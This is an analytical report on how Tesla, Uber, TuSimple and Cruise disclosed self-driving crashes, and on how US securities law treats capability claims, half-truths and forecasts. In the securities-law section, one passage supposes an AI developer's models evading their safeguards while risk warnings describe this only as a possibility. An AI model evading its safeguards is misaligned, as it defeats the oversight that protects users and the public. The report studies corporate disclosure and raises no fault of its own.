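In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a car that appeared to drive itself through ordinary streets. In a 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI work, said that the car followed a route mapped in advance, that drivers took over during practice runs, and that a test car hit a fence while trying to park. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy at the time. Tesla showed the successful run without the failed ones, which is at least close to a half-truth. The video was still on Tesla's website in August 2025.

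In August 2025 a federal judge in California certified a class action over the marketing, allowing one buyer to sue on behalf of many others. The judge did not decide whether Tesla had deceived anyone. The lead plaintiff had paid an extra $8,000, relying on the statement about hardware and on the promised coast-to-coast drive. The judge allowed the class to sue over the hardware statement because almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the package would have read Tesla's description of it. The judge did not let the class sue over the coast-to-coast promise because it had reached too few people. Musk had made that promise only four times, and one of his tweets about it drew around 300 responses.

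Tesla is trying to undo the class certification. In its opening brief to the appeals court, it argued that the plaintiff hadn't shown that buyers saw the statement (Mealey's, *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw 'Self-Driving' Claim*, 2026). The buyers replied in April 2026 that Tesla's misleading advertising had been pervasive (Chiem, *Tesla Drivers Urge 9th Circ. To Preserve False Ad Class*, 2026). At the end of August, Tesla was still asking the court to decertify the class (Law360, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

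California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought its own case over how Tesla named and described its driver-assistance features. In December 2025 a judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited the ruling in a letter to the federal road safety regulator (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing, and the DMV did not carry out its threat to suspend the company's licenses.

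Tesla's main defense is that it has always told drivers to pay attention. It stated on its website that FSD's features depended on "validation and regulatory approval", and it argued in the class action that its manuals and contracts made it "crystal clear" that the technology assists a driver and doesn't replace one. The judge accepted that the warnings existed but thought they described what the car could do at the time, whereas the hardware statement concerned what it would be able to do later, so a buyer could believe both.

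The same distinction matters to investors. Telling drivers to watch the road today does little harm to a share price based on what the car will do in five years. Tesla can therefore be frank about present limitations without hurting its share price much, provided that investors see them as temporary. The risk factors in its annual reports also do little harm, because they describe only in general terms what could go wrong, such as defects, liability claims and regulation, without disclosing how often it has.

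### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he looked away from the road to find a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within moments of the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers and marked its copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that two months later a police investigator took the car's computer to a Tesla service center, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted. For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the snapshot. In 2024 the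 lawyers recovered the computer from the police and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes.

Tesla's accounts are hard to reconcile. One of its software engineers testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the server copy, but Tesla later told the court that it had always had the data. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and said it would never have hidden the snapshot, because the data helped its case by showing that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, distances a car covers in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 miles per hour. A driver watching the road, though, could have seen the stop sign and the end of the road earlier.

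The trial judge, Beth Bloom, did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

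Tesla appealed, with support from business groups and three states. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Tesla had warned extensively about Autopilot's limits. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

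Given Bloom's finding, the case is weak evidence that Tesla hides crash data on purpose, but it is better evidence of how much outsiders depend on the company for that data. The snapshot became public only because the police had kept a damaged computer for five years and the plaintiffs refused a confidential settlement. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. If so, such data is now less likely to be discovered, and Tesla risks less by staying silent.

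### Redacted crash reports

A National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) order requires US companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold parts as confidential business information. The order covers both driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot and fully automated systems such as Robotaxi's, and Tesla now treats the two differently.

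Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports of crashes involving driver assistance, roughly 85% of the industry's total. Its customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's, so the count alone is little evidence of how safe its system is. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the narrative, the part that explains what happened, in 99.9% of its reports, and that this had not changed since 2019. Tesla also redacts the software version and whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to operate. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

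Lambert has been matching the redacted reports with local news stories by city, time, vehicle and outcome, and has found fatal crashes that newspapers covered as ordinary accidents. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that in two other fatal crashes, Teslas with driver assistance engaged had been standing still in live traffic lanes, and that Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped. A customer or investor would want to know whether the software stopped those cars.

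Tesla at first redacted every narrative in its robotaxi crash reports too, the only operator of fully automated cars to do so. Waymo, Amazon's Zoox, Avride and May Mobility all gave detailed accounts of their crashes. Tesla argued that publication would cause it "financial harm" because competitors could use the information to judge its progress. In May 2026, it refiled its old reports with the narratives visible. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists them all.

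Most of the 17 crashes were mild, though one person, a safety monitor, needed hospital attention. In seven, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In one, a dog moved into the Tesla's path, and in another, a reversing car did. In the remaining eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a pole or a curb. In two of those eight, a remote operator was driving after the software had got stuck. Those two crashes are the most damaging to the capability claim, because the software needed help and the person helping it then crashed.

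These narratives are milder than they should have been if Tesla had been withholding only its worst news. The reports already showed that the crashes had happened, so by the unraveling argument Tesla should have published the milder narratives. Instead, it withheld them for almost a year and accepted investors' suspicion. Tesla may have done so because redacting every narrative is easier to defend than redacting only some. When a company publishes its harmless crashes, people are likely to assume that every redacted one is serious.

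The argument about competitors is consistent with Verrecchia's model and could be sincere. It is more convincing as a reason to redact a software version than to redact a description of a truck hitting a stopped car. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Congress in 2023 that companies' redactions seemed to go beyond confidential business information, according to Torque News. Tesla's rivals were publishing the same kind of narrative without apparent harm, and Tesla eventually did so too. NHTSA shares responsibility for the redactions, because its chief counsel decides whether they are justified. The senators complained that the agency seems able to reject Tesla's confidentiality claims but doesn't.

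Tesla has remained more open about its robotaxi crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four more reports that July, including another collision under a remote operator's control. According to a September report collected in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger claimed to have sought medical care. But Tesla still withholds other information about its driverless cars. When NHTSA asked 21 questions about whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, the public version of Tesla's reply contained no information, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

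### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla publishes very favorable safety statistics. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot engaged, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief financial officer and board chair have both said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a human, and Musk has shown a chart with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes.

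The senators' letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, makes the usual criticisms. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. If there were three tow-away crashes for every airbag crash, a fleet exactly as safe as the national average would appear three times safer. NHTSA's data include a separate category for airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used for the comparison instead.

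Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. And it counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over to avoid danger and crashes ten seconds later, NHTSA counts the crash but Tesla doesn't. Severe crashes can also be missing from Tesla's data because they destroy the equipment that would have reported them. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage or a poor connection can prevent it from recording an event.

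More fundamentally, these figures measure a car and an attentive human together. Even if accurate, they may reveal little about how the car would perform alone, which is what the valuation depends on. Waymo's record is more direct evidence of how a car performs alone, because its cars have no human driver. According to figures in Fortune, Waymo's fleet had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles, and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes. However, NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo or Tesla from NHTSA's data alone.

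### Did disclosure grow thinner as the stakes rose?

The public record does not show that Tesla disclosed less about crashes as its share price came to depend more on autonomy. Tesla redacted nearly all the narratives in its driver-assistance crash reports in both 2019 and 2026, although autonomy probably became a larger part of its share price in between. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that companies disclose less about safety when their valuations depend more on capability claims, because a company that already redacts 99.9% of its narratives can hardly redact more.

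The robotaxi reports are a better test because Tesla could have become either more or less open in them. It became more open in May 2026, six months after shareholders tied Musk's pay to a million robotaxis and while the company was expanding the service. Under the hypothesis, it should have become more secretive. Tesla didn't explain the change, but it may have concluded that secrecy was making mild crashes look serious, in which case the valuation gave it a reason to disclose.

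Comparisons between companies also give mixed evidence. Ordinary carmakers, whose share prices depend little on autonomy, publish their crash narratives, and Tesla doesn't. Waymo publishes its narratives too, but it is a small part of Alphabet's value, so Alphabet could absorb bad news much more easily than Tesla could. May Mobility fits this pattern less well, because its whole business is self-driving vehicles and it was publishing detailed accounts while Tesla redacted everything. Depending heavily on autonomy evidently doesn't force a company to hide details of its crashes, although May Mobility is private and has no daily share price to protect.

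Tesla also has a motive for secrecy unrelated to its share price. With thousands of reported crashes and several lawsuits over deaths, any crash narrative it publishes could be used as evidence against it. Bao and colleagues linked the threat of lawsuits to more disclosure. That fits lawsuits by investors, who sue over what a company hid, but lawsuits by crash victims may have the opposite effect because the victims' lawyers can use what the company disclosed.

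## What did Uber, TuSimple and Cruise disclose after their vehicles crashed?

Outsiders know little about what Tesla's staff knew when the company described its crashes. After Uber, TuSimple and Cruise vehicles crashed, investigators or journalists obtained internal records, so outsiders can compare each company's account with what its employees knew.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Uber made its money by matching passengers with human drivers, and investors valued it at around $70 billion in early 2018. In April 2019, investors valued its self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), at $7.25 billion. That was roughly a tenth of Uber's value when it went public the next month, about the same share as for the office-software company in the earlier examples.

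The division was under pressure to show results. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that ATG aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of that year, and that its managers in Arizona wanted to give Uber's chief executive a glitch-free ride in April. ATG was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles between interventions by the cars' human operators.

On the evening of March 18, an ATG test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, the software treated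 her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it couldn't tell that she was crossing. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks.

About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognized that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to apply full braking if that could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" among the contributing factors.

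Uber immediately stopped testing on public roads after the crash and gave investigators its data, policies and simulations. When the NTSB released its findings, Uber said it regretted the crash and would "further prioritize safety," according to WNYC. In those findings, the NTSB addressed how Uber ran its tests and did not accuse the company of misdescribing the crash.

Uber had not disclosed its test cars' record from before the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most caused minor damage, but in one a car drove into a bollard, and in another an operator had to take over to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona had collected no safety information from self-driving companies, so nobody outside Uber was tracking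 these incidents.

Uber also knew that its operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them doing so, even though it rarely checked the in-car video unless someone reported a problem. In the middle of that period, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Uber told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made the second person's job simple enough for the driver to do as well. The cut is the clearest sign in the official record that Uber put the pace of testing ahead of caution, although the NTSB doesn't connect the decision to investors.

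Uber's silence only weakly supports the hypothesis that valuations based on capability claims affect what companies disclose about safety. Self-driving accounted for only about a tenth of Uber's value, yet the company still volunteered little about its earlier crashes. Arizona had no reporting rule, so Uber may have stayed quiet simply because that was easiest.

### TuSimple in Tucson, 2022

TuSimple developed self-driving trucks and had almost no other business. Investors valued it at about $8.5 billion when it went public in April 2021, and its revenue that year was about $6 million. By the following spring, its shares had lost most of their April 2021 value.

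TuSimple kept its promise to run a truck with nobody aboard by the end of 2021. That December, one of its trucks drove 80 miles at night from Tucson to a rail yard east of Phoenix, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. TuSimple and the truck maker Navistar planned to start selling a self-driving truck in 2025.

On April 6, 2022, a TuSimple truck with a driver and an engineer aboard was traveling at 65 miles per hour on a highway in Tucson when it swerved left across another lane and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. TuSimple reported the crash to federal and state officials. In a public statement, which appears in FCCR's *Autonomous Truck Crash Draws FMCSA, NHTSA Attention*, the company said that "a human error occurred" when the two operators re-engaged the self-driving mode without completing all the necessary steps. It described the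 damage as a minor scrape and said the crash was the first on-road incident it had been responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing.

An internal TuSimple report, which the Wall Street Journal obtained, was more critical of the software. As Elkins summarizes it, someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and the truck then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that the system should have erased. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University objected that it was the self-driving system that had turned the wheel. The safety blog post *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022) called the operators a "moral crumple zone", meaning people who absorb the blame for a machine's failure.

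TuSimple's statement was a half-truth. The operators did skip a step, but the software was also at fault, because it allowed the truck to turn sharply at highway speed on an expired command. TuSimple disclosed the cause that did less damage to its capability claim. Investors were paying for driverless trucks, which would have no operators to make such a mistake. Fear of liability doesn't explain the choice very well, because the operators worked for TuSimple and blaming them did little for the company legally.

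More details of TuSimple's crash emerged gradually. The federal truck safety regulator wrote to the company about it on May 26, and a regulatory disclosure became public in June. Someone leaked dashcam footage to a YouTuber, according to The Verge's *TuSimple reportedly tried to pass off a self-driving truck crash* (2022). The Journal published its article at the start of August, and TuSimple's shares fell about 8%. The next day, its chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, told analysts that the crash involved "a correctable flaw" and did not materially alter the company's plans, FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe* reports. Hou took responsibility, but the company still insisted that human error caused the crash. It had also been slow to tell Navistar.

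More than a dozen former employees, along with independent analysts, had told the Journal they worried that TuSimple was risking safety to get its product to market, according to Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Developer Under Federal Investigation After Highway Crash Prompts Safety Issues*. TuSimple did halt its self-driving operations after the crash and review them. The company said the truck regulator later closed its investigation without a penalty, according to Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident*.

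TuSimple's behavior fits the hypothesis better than Uber's. Nearly all of TuSimple's value rested on a capability claim, and its public account left out the fact most damaging to that claim. Direct evidence of motive, such as a message in which managers discussed the share price, is missing. Shareholders later sued the company.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79% of it in 2023. Investors valued Cruise at $30 billion at its peak in early 2021, and later that year GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion of revenue a year by 2030. Cruise's cars began carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco in September 2021. The director of California's DMV was due at Cruise's offices on October 3, 2023, to discuss the company's plan to expand its fleet in the city.

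At 9:29 the night before, a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's human driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) released the firm's report and filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxi services. The times below come from that report.

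| October 3 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise posts a statement about the Nissan's role. Its authors don't yet know about the dragging |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues that the car drove on for one or two car lengths, and then that the pedestrian was probably underneath |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide to leave the public statement as it is |
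| 10:30 a.m. | Employees brief NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The video fails before the dragging, and nobody mentions it |
| 11:30 a.m. | Employees brief the DMV, again without mentioning it |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report with NHTSA, without the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watch the full video and ask about the dragging, and Cruise confirms it |

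### What Cruise told the press

The first news stories blamed Cruise's car and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise had good reason to correct them, and its staff focused almost entirely on doing so that night. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege" and "drowning" in bad headlines. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended when its car hit the pedestrian.

Cruise also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." The car stopped briefly before it moved again, so the statement is arguably a half-truth, though Quinn Emanuel calls it inaccurate. Communications staff didn't know about the dragging when they drafted the statement, but they kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon of October 3, after senior members of their team had found out. Outlets including CNBC and ABC News published the statement or a close version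 of it.

The leadership team had considered correcting the record that morning. According to one person Quinn Emanuel interviewed, the team decided that Cruise "would lose credibility" by editing a statement it had already agreed on. An employee described the leaders' position as "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner." The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories and argued that Cruise was not obliged to tell the press anything.

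On October 5, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether its car had dragged the victim 20 feet, as a San Francisco politician had said. Cruise chose not to answer. The next day, Forbes published the politician's account, which was apparently the first public report of the dragging.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise planned to play a 45-second video in its briefings that showed everything and let it "speak for itself." An engineer played it from home over a poor internet connection. Before the NHTSA briefing, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly," and the team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. When the video failed, NHTSA didn't know to ask about the second movement, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

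Nobody has established how much of the video the DMV saw. Its officials said that the video ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered the full version being played, with glitches, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Just after the meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that no regulator had "really clued in" to the car's second movement. She called this a concern, so she may have meant the message as a warning. Other employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a colleague was relieved, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet."

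In its reporting order, NHTSA asks for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details." Cruise's first report left out that its vehicle had dragged the victim. The paralegal who drafted it hadn't heard about the dragging, but the deputy general counsel, who was among those who approved it, had. Before filing the second report a week later, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates. One replied that there were none, referring to the victim's condition, and the paralegal filed the original account again with a note that nothing had changed. Cruise first included the dragging in its third report, in early November, after GM had urged it to.

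By then Cruise's California business had stopped. The DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise described the dragging in a blog post the same morning. The company soon paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled the driving systems in 950 cars.

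### Error or intent?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that it would have made no sense for Cruise to hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the full video to NHTSA and showing it to city officials on the same day.

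There is also plenty of evidence that Cruise's response was disorganized. More than 200 employees passed through the online "war room" set up to manage the crisis. Cruise's chief legal officer said he didn't know about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting. Two of the four employees who met city officials had never seen the full video, and one was startled to see the car start moving again.

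Cruise's agreement with federal prosecutors goes further. In November 2024 the company admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In both accounts, technical trouble cut off the video at the NHTSA briefing, and the prosecutors' charge concerned the written report.

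Neither account is neutral, because a company may admit more than prosecutors could prove to avoid a trial, and a law firm may be cautious about accusing the clients who pay it. Quinn Emanuel didn't interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but says nothing about GM's. Any discussion of investors more likely took place at GM, whose shares were publicly traded.

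According to the documents, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging and decided not to tell the press. Poor coordination accounts for only part of Cruise's failure to tell regulators. It explains why some of the people at the briefings were uninformed and why the paralegal left the dragging out, but not so well why employees who had prepared an answer about the dragging said nothing when the video failed.

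### The penalties and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Cruise also agreed with prosecutors to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle its case. It ended up paying $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The SEC also opened an investigation, Smart Cities Dive reported, and GM's shareholders sued.

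The three fines total $2.1 million, or about 0.007% of Cruise's peak valuation. Suppose an October 3 admission of the dragging would have cut that valuation by 1%, or $300 million. If later discovery would have caused the same loss plus only the fines, concealment would have had the lower expected cost unless the chance of discovery was above 99%.

Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It couldn't carry passengers in driverless cars in California, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2023 it announced it was cutting 24% of its staff. A year later GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the crash and Cruise's handling of it were probably only part of the cause.

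Cruise's later openness also had a commercial purpose. By January 2024, the facts were public and Cruise had lost its permits, so openness was the best remaining way to protect the business. GM admitted its subsidiary's failings that month, hoping this would help get the cars back on the road, according to Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*.

### Was Cruise protecting its valuation?

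The messages Quinn Emanuel quotes are about headlines, hostile politicians and regulators, not Cruise's valuation. Employees planned to tell NHTSA that a formal investigation would be "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry." After a tense meeting in mid-October, a DMV official hinted that the department wanted to settle its questions about the crash before turning to Cruise's expansion plan. Lawyers had legal concerns about handing over video, and staff feared that one city agency would leak it.

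These concerns are hard to separate from valuation. Investors valued Cruise at billions of dollars because they expected it to run driverless taxis in many cities, which required permits, so an executive who protected the permits also protected the valuation. But an ordinary taxi company would also fear losing its license after injuring someone. The documents therefore don't show whether Cruise would have been more open if investors had expected less of it.

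GM's part in the third NHTSA report allows a rough comparison with Cruise. GM made most of its money from ordinary cars, so its value depended much less on driverless taxis than Cruise's did. As the hypothesis predicts, GM pressed for a full account, while one of Cruise's lawyers argued that the dragging could be left out. But GM did so about a month after the crash, when the dragging was already public and GM had almost nothing to lose by disclosing it. GM also had decades of experience in reporting to NHTSA, which may be why it took the written report more seriously.

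## What does US securities law require, and how have investors' lawsuits ended?

Shareholders of Tesla, TuSimple and GM sued, claiming that false or incomplete statements about self-driving had inflated the price they paid for their shares. By mid-2026, Tesla had won dismissal of the first suit against it, TuSimple had settled, and GM was no longer a defendant in a case that was continuing against Cruise.

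An investor suing for fraud under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, with scienter (intent or extreme recklessness) and in connection with the purchase or sale of shares. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it, which is usually shown by a fall in the share price when the truth came out. A failure that never becomes public can't lead to a successful suit, while disclosing one may cause the fall in price that investors need in order to sue.

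The hardest stage for investors comes early, when a judge decides whether to dismiss the case. Under a 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, the complaint must identify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading. It must also give facts that make an intent to deceive at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. The company normally doesn't have to hand over internal documents until the judge has ruled, so investors must get their facts from former employees, leaks, regulators or the press. A company that keeps its failures secret is therefore harder to sue.

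### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie*, the fuel-storage case, the investors argued, with the US government's support, that silence alone can mislead. SEC rules require companies to discuss known trends that are likely to affect their results, so investors may take silence about a trend to mean there isn't one. In the unraveling argument, by contrast, investors take silence as a sign of bad news. The US Supreme Court rejected the *Macquarie* investors' argument, so investors who sue over an omission must still identify a statement that the omission turned into a half-truth.

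The ruling gives companies a reason to avoid talking about safety. Suppose the driverless-taxi company has a low crash rate on highways and a high one in cities. If it publishes only the highway rate, investors could call that a half-truth, but if it publishes neither, they have no statement to sue over.

Listed companies have to describe their risks, so they can't avoid the subject entirely. A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that its business could suffer if outsiders misused its users' data. Investors alleged that Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let their lawsuit over the warning proceed. Facebook argued that the warning was about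 future harm to its business, not past events. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place.

Under that ruling, an AI developer's warning that its models "could" evade their safeguards may be misleading if the developer knows that one already has. A careful lawyer might fix the problem by writing that such events "have occurred and may occur again," but investors would still learn little about what happened or how often.

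### Forecasts, opinions and praise

Most capability claims are about the future, which makes them hard to sue over. The safe harbor in the same 1995 law protects a listed company's forecast if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Several appeals courts have held that adequate warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker didn't believe it. The driverless-taxi company, whose engineers think success is less likely than investors do, could therefore keep forecasting success as long as it described the obstacles properly.

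Opinions have separate protection under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision. A statement such as "We believe our cars will drive themselves next year" misleads investors if the speaker doesn't believe it or if it contains a false statement of fact. It can also mislead by leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, a chief executive who sincerely believes a car is ready may still mislead investors by saying so without mentioning that the company's engineers objected.

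In August 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing the software company GitLab of overstating what its AI features could do. The judge treated the statements as forecasts or vague praise (puffery). Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, credit the result partly to GitLab's habit of saying "we believe," "we think" and "we feel." Three former employees described shortcomings in the product, but none named an underperforming feature or explained how it fell short.

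Courts also expect investors to look beyond a slogan. In *Sneed v. Talphera* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered the slogan "Tongue and Done," which a drug maker had used to advertise an opioid tablet that goes under the tongue. The Food and Drug Administration had warned the company by letter that its advertisements were misleading. According to the law firm Cooley, which represented the company, the court held that a reasonable investor would have read the company's other disclosures, and that the letter did not settle whether the slogan misled investors. By the same reasoning, the 2025 ruling that Tesla marketed Autopilot deceptively in California doesn't establish that the company deceived its shareholders.

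### Private companies

Rule 10b-5 covers the sale of any security, including shares in a private company. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up. They said he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when overseas workers were completing them by hand.

The safe harbor covers only companies that already file reports with the SEC, so a private developer, unlike Tesla, can't use it to protect its forecasts. But investors in private companies face other obstacles, because they have no daily share price by which to measure what the bad news cost them, and each must prove that they relied on the statement. Buyers of widely traded shares can usually argue instead that the market price reflected the statement. Large investors can also negotiate for private information,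 so a frontier AI developer might tell its backers about a failure without telling the public.

### The 2023 lawsuit against Tesla

Tesla investor Thomas Lamontagne sued the company and Musk in February 2023, and two pension and benefit funds later took over as lead plaintiffs. They claimed that Tesla had made false statements about self-driving between 2019 and 2023, and that recalls of cars with FSD had revealed the truth, according to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case in September 2024. She found that most of the statements fell under the safe harbor, were too general to sue over, or were not false when Tesla made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). She allowed the investors to rewrite their complaint, but they appealed instead.

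The investors lost their appeal on December 2, 2025. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that they hadn't adequately alleged that anything Musk and Tesla had said about safety, capability or timing was false.

Musk had said that Tesla's technology made driving safer. The court read this alongside Tesla's warning that the technology needs "a fully attentive driver," and took Musk to mean that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it. Evidence that drivers often had to intervene did not contradict that claim. On this reading, Musk's claim, like Tesla's published safety figures, gave investors no information about how safe the car would be without a driver.

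Musk had said that the technology was "capable of zero intervention drives," which could be true of a car that completes some trips without help but needs it on others. The court noted that Musk had also said he still had to intervene, so investors could not take the phrase to mean that the car had reached full autonomy.

On timing, the court treated at least four of the eight statements as opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk didn't believe them. The investors relied partly on letters that Tesla sent to California's DMV in late 2020 and March 2021. The court said the letters could not show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them. It also said that Tesla had not told the DMV that his timetable was impossible. Tesla had told the DMV that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement," and had been equivocal about whether it could reach full autonomy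 by the end of the year. Investors deciding how much to pay for autonomy might have wanted to hear the same doubts.

The court also found no strong evidence of scienter. Tesla had warned investors that its technology was highly complex and might take longer than planned, which counted against an intent to deceive. Musk had boasted of close involvement in the engineering, but the investors couldn't say what he had learned from it that contradicted his statements.

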